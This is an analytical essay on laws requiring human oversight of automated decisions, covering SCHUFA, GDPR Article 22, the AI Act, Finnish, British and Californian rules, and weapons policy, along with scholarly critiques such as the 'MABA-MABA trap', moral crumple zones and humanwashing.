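In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), which the Court of Justice decided on 7 December 2023, the human involved in the lending decision worked for the bank, not for the company that calculated the applicant's score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sends this score to banks. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the details secret, and argued that it made no decisions because the bank chose whether to lend.

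Article 22 applies only when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. Under SCHUFA's argument, no company met all three conditions. The agency had calculated a number automatically but had not decided anything, and the bank had made a decision but could point to an employee who took it.

The Court closed this gap by treating the score itself as a decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it in entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The German court had found that a poor score led the bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, applicants would lose the protection of Article 22. They would also have trouble obtaining an explanation, because the bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculates the score.

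The judgment makes it much harder to avoid the rules by putting the software and the person in separate organisations. The Court did not specify how heavily a bank must rely on a score to "draw strongly" on it. A bank that follows the score in 99 of 100 cases clearly does, but if it overrules the score in 30 of 100 after looking at payslips, the agency has a decent argument that its score is only advice. The Court also left the German court to decide whether a German statute on scoring brought the practice within one of the exceptions. In a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated assessment actually used their data.

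The AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR have different thresholds. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, software that recommends a specific outcome counts as influencing the decision under the AI Act, no matter how often the caseworker disagrees. Article 22 applies only when the person adds little or nothing to the decision. A benefits office whose caseworkers really examine each recommendation can therefore fall outside Article 22, but its software is still high-risk under the AI Act.

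Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also let a company rely on contractual necessity even if a human could have made the decision. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, reports that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but EDRi assessed an earlier draft, so its account may not reflect that position. Negotiations will start once the European Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The present wording applies until negotiations finish.

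### Complaints, and decisions that need discretion

Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, an online platform must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after it removes or restricts their content, suspends their account or cuts off their earnings. It must decide these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. The EU's 2019 copyright directive also requires human review when a user disputes the blocking of an upload.

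"Under the supervision of" is a looser phrase than "by". Suppose software drafts answers to 500 complaints and one qualified employee looks through them in batches. She is supervising, and the platform could argue that the answers are not solely automated. Whether a court would agree may depend on whether she ever changes anything, which is the kind of question the GDPR guidelines raise. Small platforms are generally exempt, and so are services such as private cloud storage that do not distribute content to the public.

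Finland restricts automated decisions by type of case. Under a 2023 amendment to its Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may automate a decision only if it has assessed in advance that nothing in the matter calls for case-by-case discretion. If part of the matter does, an official must assess that part before software may complete the decision. A person must also have written the rules the software follows, which excludes models that learn their own rules. The individual concerned must normally be able to request a free internal review.

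Finland lets a program decide only if it follows rules written by people, whereas the AI Act doesn't cover such programs. The Finnish approach also makes the official's task clearer, because she has a specific question to answer, such as whether a lump sum of overdue wages is regular income, instead of a general duty to monitor the program.

Its weak point is that the agency itself carries out the advance assessment. If the agency adopts a rule that every payment counts as income for the month in which it arrives, the question about overdue wages no longer seems to need discretion. The agency may adopt such a rule only as far as the underlying benefits law allows, but a claimant would have to challenge the rule to find out whether this one is allowed.

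### Britain and California define the human

Britain rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. A decision is now based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how much the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

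The definition turns the old European guidance against token reviewers into statute. But it now matters less, because an organisation in Britain may generally let software make significant decisions alone, provided that it informs the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter limits apply mainly to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. A British benefits office could therefore remove the caseworkers who approve ordinary claims and keep only those who answer complaints, although many claims contain health information.

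Rules from California's privacy regulator cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Businesses must give notice before using it, explain decisions on request and usually let people opt out. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. Businesses already using such technology must comply by 1 January 2027.

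The technology falls outside these rules if a human is sufficiently involved, which means she must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision. Companies and anyone who wants to challenge them can use these requirements as a checklist. But a business that meets them does not have to tell the applicant that software produced the recommendation, whereas the AI Act would require notice for many of the same decisions. The rules also apply only to businesses, so they do not cover a public benefits office.

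California's civil rights rules on employment, in force since October 2025, cover both systems that make employment decisions and systems that help humans make them. An employer whose software screens out older applicants therefore cannot defend against a discrimination claim by saying that a manager approved the shortlist.

### Dismissals and medical claims

US state legislatures have recently moved towards rules for particular kinds of decision. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, surveys these laws and bills and finds little agreement in their wording. Some require "review", others "meaningful review" or "affirmative review", and others only that a business not rely "solely" on AI. A 2025 Virginia law requires "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions. Under some bills, a business would not have to tell people that it used AI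 if a human had reviewed the document, so a cursory review could be enough to avoid disclosure.

California's SB 947, which Khan described as a bill in August 2026, would let employers use algorithmic recommendations only to assist with decisions such as hiring, firing and promotion. A human reviewer would have to corroborate the recommendation independently and compile their own evidence about the worker. Governor Newsom vetoed a related bill, SB 7, in October 2025.

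The requirement for independent evidence is stricter than California's privacy rules, which let the reviewer start from the machine's output. If scheduling software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker for low productivity, the manager would have to check other evidence, such as the worker's shift records or a supervisor's account, before agreeing. She might then learn that he had spent the week training two new colleagues. An employer could get around such a rule by leaving the dismissal to a human but using software to harm the worker earlier, for example by cutting his shifts until he resigns. How well a law prevents this depends on how broadly it defines an employment decision.

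Health insurance has the clearest professional requirements. Khan reports that a 2026 Washington law will require a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit. Only denials require review, so software can approve treatment by itself. This reserves physicians' limited time for decisions where a mistake would hurt the patient, although an insurer might still wear patients down by having software ask for more documents instead of refusing.

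A California law that took effect in January 2025 bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must make those decisions, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. According to Khan, Texas went further and banned algorithms from denying healthcare benefits.

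Some of these measures also give rights to the person in the loop. A 2025 federal bill would let healthcare workers override a clinical system's output when, in their professional judgement, this was best for the patient. A California bill, AB 2575, would shield them from liability when an AI system causes harm. The AI Act requires that an overseer be able to override the system, but Articles 14 and 26 do not protect an employee whose manager dislikes how often she overrides it.

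### Human judgement over weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated them. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target.

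In a 2018 paper for the UN weapons talks, the US government said that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. A commander may exercise judgement by choosing where and when to launch a weapon that finds its own target. That would not meet the Human Rights Watch definition of a human in the loop, which requires a human command to deliver force.

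The directive's firmest human check comes much earlier. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it, but they don't review individual attacks. Semi-autonomous weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend a ship or base against a sudden missile attack. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

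Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. By 2025 their working draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", with possible limits on the types of target and on how long and over how large an area a weapon could operate. Their mandate was to agree by consensus on elements of a possible instrument and report to the Convention's review conference in November 2026. It left open whether the instrument would be binding. Because agreement requires consensus, a single state can keep a stricter definition of control out of the text.

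### The rules side by side

| Rule | What triggers it | What the person must be able to do | Who arranges it | A change that may escape it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027) | A high-risk use or product | Understand, monitor, interpret, override and stop the system | Provider designs, deployer staffs | Limit the software to filing or general reference, without profiling |
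| AI Act, Article 14(5) | A remote biometric match | Confirm the match separately from a second person | Provider and deployer | A law that finds the check disproportionate for police or border authorities |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision by software alone | Change the decision after considering the relevant data | The organisation responsible for the data | Add a reviewer with real influence |
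| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | A user's complaint | Supervise the answer | Online platform | Let software draft answers for batch supervision |
| Finland's Administrative Procedure Act | An authority automates decisions | Write the rules and assess anything that needs discretion | The authority | Replace a discretionary question with a fixed rule |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Reconsider the decision on request | The organisation responsible for the data | Add meaningful involvement before the decision |
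| California privacy rules | Software replaces human decision-making in a significant decision | Interpret the output, analyse other relevant information and change the decision | The business | Add a reviewer who meets all three conditions |
| California SB 947 (bill) | An algorithmic recommendation on hiring, firing or promotion | Gather independent evidence | The employer | Use software on matters the bill does not count as employment decisions |
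| Washington physician review | An algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit | Review the denial as a physician | The insurer | Delay the claim instead of denying it |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Development or fielding of an autonomous weapon | Exercise "appropriate" judgement over the use of force | The Department of Defense | Have an operator select the targets, or obtain a waiver of the senior review |

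## Do these rules assume that human and machine contributions can be separated?

Most of these rules require a human overseer and specify what she must be able to do, but few specify how well she and the software must perform together. Critics think this reveals a mistaken assumption that the software supplies speed and consistency, the person supplies judgement, and a good decision is the sum of the two.

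### Five cases of adding or removing a person

Jones tests this picture against what happened after lawmakers and judges acted. In three of her five cases, the law removed a human from the loop or encouraged others to do so, while in the other two it kept a human in the loop.

Jones's oldest case is from the American railroads. So many workers were dying or getting hurt that in 1893 Congress gave the companies five years to fit automatic couplers to all freight cars. In 1894, one employee in 428 died and one in 33 was injured. After the companies had complied, one in 357 died and one in 19 was injured, which raised the death rate by about 20 per cent and the injury rate by over 70 per cent. Jones blames Congress for automating a task without considering how workers dealt with the cars and with each other. Deaths and injuries fell by 75 per cent between 1920 and 1940, after the railroads had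 begun to report accidents and run safety programmes. But her rates cover all railroad employees, and she has no separate figures for coupling, which may have become safer while other work became more dangerous.

The second case concerns the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts government searches. In *United States v. Karo*, a suspect accepted a container with a radio beacon hidden inside. The Supreme Court held that agents did not invade his privacy until they monitored the signal. Jones takes such cases to mean that no search occurs until information reaches a human being. If so, the government can avoid the restriction by keeping people out of the process, and the National Security Agency's procedures did count data as "collected" only after processing had made it intelligible. Article 22 of the GDPR creates the opposite incentive, because an organisation can escape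 it by adding a person. However, *Karo* may not support so broad a rule. The Court compared the unmonitored beacon to a microphone that a policeman hasn't switched on, but a computer that stores everyone's phone records is already operating. Jones accepts that the question was still unsettled in 2015.

Traffic cameras replace the police officer at a junction. They reduce red-light running, but drivers who know about a camera also brake differently, and more of them get hit from behind. Jones concludes that cameras have made many junctions more dangerous, but she doesn't count the extra rear-end collisions or the side-on crashes that the cameras prevented, and she would need to compare the two to establish this. She also cites an experiment in which programmers turned traffic law into software. Their programs differed significantly in how many tickets they issued, so the programmers were exercising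 discretion that had belonged to the officer.

US law has restricted automated telephone calls since 1991, because a machine can disturb far more households than a person can. A political campaign may have volunteers dial any number by hand, but it needs prior consent to make automated calls to mobile phones. Jones objects that people dislike unwanted calls whoever makes them, and that the distinction hurts candidates who can't afford many callers. The objection seems hasty, because a volunteer can make only so many calls in an evening. Requiring a human therefore limits the number of calls, even if each one is just as annoying.

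Her last case is the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which contained the predecessor of Article 22. She argues that the right to avoid solely automated decisions did little to prevent errors by either people or machines. It could even favour the privileged, because if software treats everyone alike, those who avoid it and reach a human official may be the people whom officials have always treated well. This is a reasonable worry, but she offers no data on whether it happened.

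Jones warns that she discusses each case only briefly and that the five may not reflect a general trend. The cases are also hard to use as evidence against human oversight, because she has evidence of worse outcomes only for the railroads and the cameras, where the law removed the human. In the two cases where the law kept a human involved, she argues mainly from what the rule leaves out. Her cases do support a more modest conclusion, that people change their behaviour around a machine and that a law can fail to achieve its aim if it doesn't account for this.

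### Working backwards from the solution

Koulu looks for the same assumption in the wording of policy. She uses Carol Bacchi's method, "What's the Problem Represented to Be?", which starts from a proposed solution and works out what the problem would have to be for the solution to make sense. For example, a town that responds to vandalism with a curfew treats the problem as teenagers being out at night, rather than as teenagers having nowhere to go. The analyst then looks for what this account of the problem takes for granted and leaves out, and examines her own argument in the same way.

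Koulu applies the method to three EU documents: the Commission's strategy *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), the expert group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), and the Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Part of the officially stated problem is that people may not trust AI enough to use it. The guidelines add that AI could undermine human autonomy, and recommend human oversight to protect it.

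Working backwards, she finds a different problem, which is that the technology acts by itself and people must bring it under control. The documents describe AI systems that "display intelligent behaviour" and may manipulate or deceive people, but they hardly mention the developers who build these systems or the organisations that use them. The human in control is an abstract figure with no particular expertise. None of the documents discusses decisions that people and software make jointly. If the technology is seen as the source of the problem, a human supervisor looks like the natural remedy, and remedies aimed at companies, such as competition law, are easy to forget.

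The choice of verbs is weak evidence for this, because an engineer can say that a thermostat senses the temperature without thinking of the thermostat as an agent. The guidelines also partly acknowledge the limits of oversight, since they describe human intervention in every decision cycle as often "neither possible nor desirable".

Another sentence Koulu quotes supports her argument better. According to the guidelines, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. This treats oversight as a quantity that a developer can trade against testing. But how much an overseer catches depends on how the system behaves and what it shows the overseer, so a developer has to test the two together to know how much other testing the overseer can replace.

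Koulu acknowledges that she assumes people often fail at repetitive monitoring, and that other readings of the documents are possible. The documents were also non-binding and came before the AI Act, but she considers them important because a concept is harder to challenge once legislators have turned it into rights and duties.

### The MABA-MABA trap

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap" in *Humans in the Loop*. "MABA-MABA", a nickname for the Fitts list, stands for "men are better at, machines are better at". Policymakers fall into the trap when they notice that an algorithm is bad at something, recall that people are good at it, and add a person to the process. The approach is common. Crootof and colleagues cite a survey by Ben Green that found more than forty US government policies requiring some human involvement in algorithmic decisions.

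They agree that people and algorithms have different strengths. A driver who has never seen a kangaroo will still steer around one, and an algorithm handles its thousandth case the same way as its first. But it is a mistake to assume that each will keep its strengths when they work together. The person may slow the machine down and make its decisions less consistent, while the machine may work too fast for the person to consider the circumstances of each case.

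Suppose, using invented numbers, that the benefits office's software gets 100 of the day's 1,000 claims wrong. If caseworkers studied the files without seeing the software's answers, they would spot 80 of these errors. A policymaker who adds the caseworkers' strengths to the software's will expect 20 errors to remain. But the caseworkers see the word "refuse" before they open the file, and they have two minutes to review it. If they spot only 20 errors under these conditions, 80 remain.

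If the software makes E errors and the caseworkers catch a share c of them, E × (1 − c) errors remain. The formula is correct, but the policymaker has taken c from people working alone, and c changes with the software, the screen and the workload. The formula also leaves out correct decisions that the caseworkers wrongly reverse. If there are enough of those, the office would make fewer errors without the caseworkers.

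Even taking control back from a machine can make matters worse. The destroyer USS John McCain had a new navigation system that kept making errors, so its captain often ran it in manual mode. He did not know that this mode disabled several safeguards and let helmsmen transfer the steering from one station to another without realising it. A display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. In August 2017 the crew believed they could not steer, and the ship hit another vessel, killing ten sailors. The captain had good reason to distrust the system, but switching to manual mode changed how the ship was controlled as well as removing the faulty automation.

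A person may also have good judgement and be afraid to use it. Many US states require doctors to consult an algorithm before they prescribe controlled drugs such as opioids. The company behind NarxCare, one such risk score, insists that the score does not replace a doctor's diagnosis. But according to Crootof and colleagues, a doctor who overrules it risks prosecution for overprescribing. If a cancer patient gets a bad score because she has seen several specialists, her doctor may understand why and still refuse the prescription.

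One of their examples, however, suggests that adding a person can help a great deal. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involved. An audit later found that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong. Where a human had reviewed the case, the error rate was 44 per cent, which is still terrible, and the reviewed cases may have differed from the others. It is a mistake to assume the size of the benefit from human review without measuring it.

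### Three claims about humans and machines

Critics often attack "the human-machine dichotomy" as if it were one claim. It contains at least three:

- **Difference:** humans and machines are different kinds of thing.
- **Addition:** their contributions to a decision can be separated and summed.
- **Authority:** a decision gains a standing from the fact that a human made it, which no machine could give it.

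Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. A horse and its rider are different kinds of animal, but nobody could predict their time over a course by adding up what each does alone. Likewise, a person may think that only a judge should send people to prison, even if a computer would predict more accurately who will reoffend.

The rules need different claims in order to make sense:

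| Rule | Difference | Addition | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 in general | Yes, in abilities | Only that the person reduces the risk overall | No |
| AI Act, two-person biometric check | Yes, in abilities | Yes, each officer must add a further check | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Separation, but no sum | Yes, for the right to human intervention |
| Finland's rule on discretion | Yes, software may not exercise discretion | Separation of the discretionary part from the rest | Yes |
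| California SB 947 (bill) | Yes, in abilities | Yes, but the reviewer must gather her own evidence | No |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes | No | Yes, over the use of force |
| Fourth Amendment, as Jones reads it | Yes, only human access counts as a search | Separation, but no sum | No |

Article 22 shows why separating human and machine contributions is easier to defend than summing them. To apply it, a court must decide whether a person had any real influence on the result, but it need not decide whether that person improved it. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice recognised that a decision a bank employee formally makes may in substance be the machine's. The Court could not have reasoned this way if it had assumed that the two contributions were always separate.

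The two-person check relies more heavily on the assumption that each check adds separate protection. If each officer wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will wrongly confirm only one in a hundred. But both officers see a face that the software picked out because it resembles the suspect's. A close resemblance that fools the first officer may well fool the second, and the rate could then be nearer one in ten. SB 947 handles this problem better because it would require the reviewer to look for evidence outside the software, although she would still know what the software had recommended.

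The critics' evidence mostly challenges the assumption that human and machine abilities can be added together. Jones suggests that the distinction between man and machine is false, then says more cautiously that it is at least too unstable to base policy on. Her cases support the more cautious claim. For example, drivers who brake hard because of a camera show that people respond to machines, but people could do so even if they had nothing in common with machines. Crootof and colleagues accept that humans and machines have different abilities and dispute only that these can be added together.

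Krištofík (2026), in *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, more directly disputes the assumption that humans and machines are different, objecting to the way EU policy contrasts the machine with a human who has "unique and inalienable moral status". This dispute is about what humans are, and settling it would tell us little about whether a caseworker will notice the back pay.

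All this leaves authority largely intact. Koulu suggests that it appeals because law treats only humans, and organisations that it regards as persons, as capable of making decisions, so a human can help to justify a decision even if she supervises the software badly. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for a human in the loop, several of which do not depend on accuracy. She may correct errors or take over when the system fails, but she may also give reasons, protect the dignity of the person affected, bear responsibility, represent other people's values, slow the process down, keep a job, or connect the system with its users. They also cite a 2021 study in which people considered a legal decision less legitimate the more AI was involved, though this does not show whether that perception is justified.

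Still, a person's authority must depend at least partly on what that person contributes. If the warehouse worker appeals and an official reads the software's answer back to her, a human has heard her only nominally.

### Does Article 14 simply add a person?

A defender of the AI Act can reply that its text already takes these criticisms into account. Article 14 mentions automation bias, which is an effect of the machine on the person, and requires a suitable interface and proportionate oversight measures. These provisions suggest that legislators recognised that machines can affect human judgement.

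The reply also answers part of Crootof and colleagues' criticism of the Act, because they were writing about the 2021 draft. That draft required the organisation using a system to follow the provider's instructions on oversight, but gave it no separate duty to train the overseer or give her authority. Article 26 now contains such a duty. They also feared that anyone the law expected to "fully understand" a system would be overloaded, and would be blamed when it failed. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" reduce that danger.

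The reply is weaker on automation bias, because the Act relies on overseers being aware of the bias. Crootof and colleagues cite an experiment by Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača in which warning people about the limitations of the machine advising them had only limited effects.

Their most serious objection also still applies. The Act divides duties between the provider and the organisation that uses the system, so no one is responsible for the human and the machine as a whole. The software company designs the caseworkers' screen and the benefits office sets their workload, but neither controls both. Each could make a reasonable effort, and the caseworkers might still miss 80 of the 100 errors. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 specifically requires anyone to measure how many errors remain after the caseworkers' review. The Act thus recognises that human and machine affect each other,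 but it divides oversight as if each organisation could handle its half separately.

The provider's instructions could connect the two halves, since the office has to follow them. If the provider tested its software with real caseworkers, found that they needed ten minutes per claim to catch most errors, and wrote this into the manual, the office would need 24 caseworkers instead of five. But a rival whose manual recommended only "sufficient time" could sell its software much more easily.

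## Does the requirement narrow what people do?

Ten minutes per claim would help the caseworkers catch the software's errors, but caseworkers also explain decisions, answer for them and hear things that the forms don't cover. If the law describes caseworkers only as a check on the software, the office has less reason to keep those other duties. Critics of oversight rules also complain that the rules turn trained officials into interchangeable "humans", and that everyone else who shaped the decision is overlooked.

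### Nine jobs for a person in the loop

The nine roles that Crootof and colleagues distinguish give an idea of how much there is to lose.

| Role | What the person is there for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To improve the result | A doctor rejects a risk estimate that assumes blood transfusions, because her patient is a Jehovah's Witness |
| Resilience | To take over or stop the system in an emergency | A pilot takes the controls when the autopilot sends the plane into a dive |
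| Justificatory | To give reasons | An official tells a prisoner why he did not get parole |
| Dignitary | To treat the person affected as a person | A judge passes sentence instead of a program |
| Accountability | To answer for the decision | A doctor reads the software's advice, decides on treatment and takes responsibility |
| Stand-in | To show that somebody has done something about automation | An agency points to its reviewer when critics complain |
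| Friction | To slow things down | A trader has to approve each high-speed trade |
| Warm body | To keep a job | A driver stays at the wheel of an automated truck |
| Interface | To connect the system with its users | A tax adviser enters a client's details and translates the jargon that comes back |

People in the corrective role do more than fix plain mistakes. The Jehovah's Witness's doctor adjusts a sensible general rule to an unusual patient. Someone who checks face-recognition matches may be there to counteract a bias, since such software has made more mistakes about Black women than about White men.

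These roles have different requirements. A person who corrects errors must be able to change the result. A person who gives reasons must understand how the machine reached its answer but doesn't need the power to change it, and a person who absorbs liability only has to be present.

Crootof and colleagues find that policymakers rarely state what role they want the human overseer to play. When laws indicate a purpose, it is usually to correct errors. Article 14 of the AI Act and California's privacy rules both equip the overseer to find and change bad outputs, though the AI Act's stop button also adds some resilience. Neither requires the overseer to explain anything to the person affected. The AI Act mentions fundamental rights, and Crootof and colleagues read the 2021 draft as partly concerned with dignity, though they found it odd to protect dignity with the methods of product safety. The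 GDPR is a clearer exception because it gives people a right to express their point of view, which does little for them unless somebody listens.

Suppose a caseworker spends 20 minutes explaining a correct refusal to a worried claimant. An office that counts corrections will regard that time as wasted, because she corrected nothing. But no statute forbids the conversation. A requirement that names only correction narrows her job if the office treats the legal minimum as the whole job, and an office short of money might do that anyway.

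The label can also hide a requirement's purpose. Professionals who want to keep their jobs often argue that machines need someone to correct them. If accuracy were the real concern, a legislature could require better software instead, so Crootof and colleagues want the aim of protecting jobs to be stated openly.

### From official to "human"

Koivisto, who wrote the Verfassungsblog essay with Schwemer, is more concerned with the person's status. Leiden University's *Humans as a Legal Technology* (2026) summarises a lecture in which she described the overseers in European technology rules as "new humans". Administrative law traditionally deals with civil servants, who have an office, training and duties. The newer rules give legal functions such as oversight and intervention to an abstract human whose main qualification is not being a machine. Koivisto thinks lawmakers took this figure from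 the language of technology.

The human overseer also differs from the human in human rights law. A claimant has rights simply because she is human, and the law treats her as an end in herself, whereas the overseer is a means of controlling technology. Koivisto objects that calling both "human" puts them on the same side, opposite the machine. But the caseworker exercises the state's power over the claimant, with or without software, and the claimant may need protection from the caseworker too.

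The legislation supports only part of this argument. The AI Act and the Digital Services Act require competent or qualified people, but most of the abilities listed in Article 14 of the AI Act concern the system. A benefits office could hire someone who knows the software thoroughly but has never decided a claim, and argue that she is competent to oversee it. She would know what the risk score means, but perhaps not how benefits law treats back pay.

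Washington State's new health insurance law shows that a legislature can require more than human involvement. Its sponsor, Senator Tina Orwall, argued that only physicians should be able to deny care because they have taken an oath to do no harm, according to Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026). On her argument, the authority to deny care comes from the profession, so an insurer could not meet the requirement by hiring a non-physician to check the computer.

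### Who seems to decide

A caseworker's name at the bottom of a letter suggests that she read the file. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) distinguishes whether a human is in the loop from whether one appears to be. It counts someone as in the loop if a machine sorts the cases first and the person then has meaningful influence over individual ones. A caseworker who signs everything without reading it is therefore a gate for Baum and Laux, but by this definition she only appears to be in the loop.

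| | A human has real influence | No human has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to be involved** | Manifest humanity: a doctor makes a diagnosis with the help of a scan | Skeuomorphic humanity: customers take a chatbot for an employee |
| **No human appears to be involved** | Faux automation: a robot seems to steer itself, but a remote driver controls it | Full automation: a machine draws lottery numbers |

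A skeuomorph is a design feature that has outlived its function, such as the shutter click on a phone camera. A person in an automated system may be one too. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe a clerk at a motor vehicle office who can answer complaints only by saying that the computer won't let her do anything else.

Both mismatches are commercially attractive. Companies and agencies may keep a person in a visible role in an automated system because people would be put off without one. Developers may advertise a system as automatic while people still do part of the work, hoping to automate that part later.

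Brennan-Marquez and colleagues argue that such mismatches deprive people of a fair chance to contest a decision and make it harder for the public to judge whether it wants that kind of decision automated. The warehouse worker might give up if she thought a caseworker had weighed her payslip. If the letter called the decision automatic while contractors were reading the payslips, she would complain about the software, and nobody would ask how long the contractors had for each payslip.

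An oversight requirement can produce skeuomorphic humanity, the mere appearance of human involvement, because adding a name to a letter is cheaper than paying someone to read the file. The European guidelines on the GDPR are meant to prevent this by not counting the involvement of people who have no real influence on the result.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues exclude the people who write the code, design the product or help train it from their definition. They want to study how a decision affects a particular person, and including everyone who had worked on the system would make it hard to make useful distinctions. But this leaves out some of the people with the most influence over the warehouse worker's refusal. A designer may have decided how the software should treat a large payment. If the software was trained on old claims, the clerks who labelled them also shaped its output. A technician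 may have known for months that the wage data arrived without a label for back pay.

The warehouse worker herself knew what the payment was. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, remark that people subject to a decision rarely count as in the loop. Requiring the office to ask her about the payment before refusing her might have done more good than a second caseworker.

### The moral crumple zone

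When other people's contributions are hard to see, the visible person may take the blame for them. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technological system by putting the blame on the nearest human operator.

Her older example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained out. Backup water could not get through because someone had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the water level,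 and an indirect one misled them into thinking there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

The operators made the accident worse, but managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe and had told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. Two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident mainly on "Human Error". The presidential commission criticised the plant's management but also wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not failed.

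Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot switched off and the computer stopped protecting the aircraft against a stall, in which the wings lose lift. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned, so the right action seemed to cause the problem. Neither pilot could tell from his control stick what the other was doing. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

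French investigators listed training and the aircraft's feedback to the pilots among the causes, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish thinks certification encourages this focus. Regulators certify an autopilot as software, although in practice it works together with a pilot. The autopilot on Flight 447 had handed over control as it was meant to, so officially only the pilots could have failed. The pilots had also had little chance to develop their skills, because the automation did most of the flying.

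In May 2026, a Paris appeal court reached almost the opposite conclusion. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), it found the two companies "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each of them the maximum, 225,000 euros. The presiding judge said the lower court that acquitted them in 2023 had overlooked the causal chain in which the pilots acted. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal.

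The verdict is compatible with Elish's argument, since she expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, and the victims' families had to pursue this case for 17 years. Still, it shows that blame can shift. The court may have overcorrected, because the official investigation found that pilot error was one of several causes.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while its screen showed that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could not have known. The press did not report the accidents until nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators are more likely to be blamed if they had some chance to act, even a poor one.

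Other cases fit the pattern. Boeing initially blamed the pilots after two 737 Max crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Crootof and colleagues recount that investigators then found a design flaw in the flight-control software and that Boeing had misled the regulator about it, which left pilots with inadequate training materials. After the USS John McCain collision, the US Navy charged the captain with homicide and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the navigation system.

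None of this establishes that oversight laws create scapegoats. Elish studies public blame, mainly in America, and leaves legal liability aside. But she does point to US regulations that have for decades made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even as automation has taken over more of the flying. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, an earlier Data & Society history by Elish and Tim Hwang, also finds that the focus on human responsibility has persisted as machines replace human action.

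*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares today's AI with past technological disasters, gives the example of a nurse who must check a medical chatbot. If the chatbot recommends a drug that would harm the patient and she misses the error, she gets the blame. The example is hypothetical, but it shows how a hospital could benefit from having someone to blame, even if she catches few errors.

### "Humanwashing"

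Companies can benefit from the human in the loop before anything goes wrong. Wilson and colleagues argue that the phrase "human in the loop" makes a system sound safe without specifying what the human does. They call this "humanwashing", after greenwashing, in which a company makes its products sound better for the environment than they are.

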